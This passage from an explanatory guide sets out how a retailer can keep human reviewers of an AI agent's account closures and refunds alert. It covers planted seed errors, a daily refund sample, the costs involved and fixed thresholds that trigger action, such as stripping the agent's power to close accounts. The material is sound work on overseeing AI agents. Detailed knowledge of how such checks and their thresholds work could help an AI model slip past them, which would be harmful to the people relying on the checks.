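| Investigating closures without the agent | 12 cases at 45 minutes, replacing ten-minute reviews | 7 |
| Practising rare cases | One two-hour session for three people | 6 |
| Preparing and removing seeded errors | 20 errors at 15 minutes | 5 |
| Reviewing seeded errors | 20 reviews at ten minutes | 3.3 |
| Checking a random sample of refunds | 300 refunds at four minutes | 20 |
| Discussing mistakes and false alarms | One one-hour meeting for three people | 3 |
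| Total | | 44.3 |

Priya investigates three closures by hand in each of the first and third weeks, and Tom does the same in the second and fourth. Every third practice session is a rehearsal for a day without the agent. The supervisor plants one error a day at a random point in the queue, so about 3% of what Priya and Tom review is fake, which is within the usual range at airports. They check 15 refunds a day rather than all 300 at the end of the month, so they notice a sudden problem within days.

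At $30 an hour, all this costs about $1,330 a month, including $600 for the refund sample. If the error rate for refunds rose from 0.5% to 2%, the retailer would lose about $17,000 more a month. The sample therefore pays for itself if it reveals such a problem a month sooner once every two years.

The other $730 goes on practice and seeded errors. Each percentage point added to the catch rate for closures is worth about $400 a month, so this spending is worthwhile if it keeps the catch rate about two points higher. That seems likely, but nobody has shown it for people reviewing agents. If the agent proposed only one closure a day, the same programme would have to raise the catch rate by about 37 points, and the retailer would do better to have people handle closures instead.

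The retailer should decide in advance which results call for action, because it will be tempted to explain away a bad month:

| Result | What the retailer does |
|---|---|
| Reviewers catch 12 or fewer of the month's 20 seeds | Looks at every miss within a week |
| They catch fewer than 42 of the last 60 | Lets the agent freeze accounts for 48 hours but not close them, until it has fixed the cause |
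| Most misses come late in the day or late in a batch | Shortens the queue or adds a reviewer |
| A reviewer misses the same kind of error when rested and with the right records | Retrains that reviewer and gives those cases to someone else in the meantime |
| Reviewers refuse more than 10% of sound closures | Retrains them on false alarms |
| The sample of 300 refunds contains five or more errors | Lowers the agent's refund limit until it finds the cause |

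These limits allow for some chance variation. Reviewers with a true catch rate of 80% would catch 12 or fewer of 20 seeds in about 3% of months, and fewer than 42 of 60 about 2% of the time. If their true rate had dropped to 60%, they would catch fewer than 42 more than 90% of the time. An agent that gets 0.5% of refunds wrong would produce five or more errors in the sample in about 2% of months.

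Measuring one reviewer's catch rate reliably takes longer. Priya and Tom each see about ten seeds a month, so it takes six months to collect 60 for either of them. If the supervisor suspects a problem with Tom sooner, Tom can take the test set of old cases. A short test will still misjudge some reviewers. With a pass mark of 14 out of 20, a reviewer whose true catch rate is 80% would pass 91% of the time, but one whose rate is 60% would still pass 25% of the time.

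When the catch rate falls, the supervisor should first check whether reviewers had the records they needed, because retraining can't make up for missing information. If they had the records, the supervisor can disguise some of the missed cases and give them to the same reviewers again when the workload is light. If a reviewer now catches them, she still has the skill and probably needs a shorter queue or a better reason to read closely. If she misses them again, she needs more practice at investigating.
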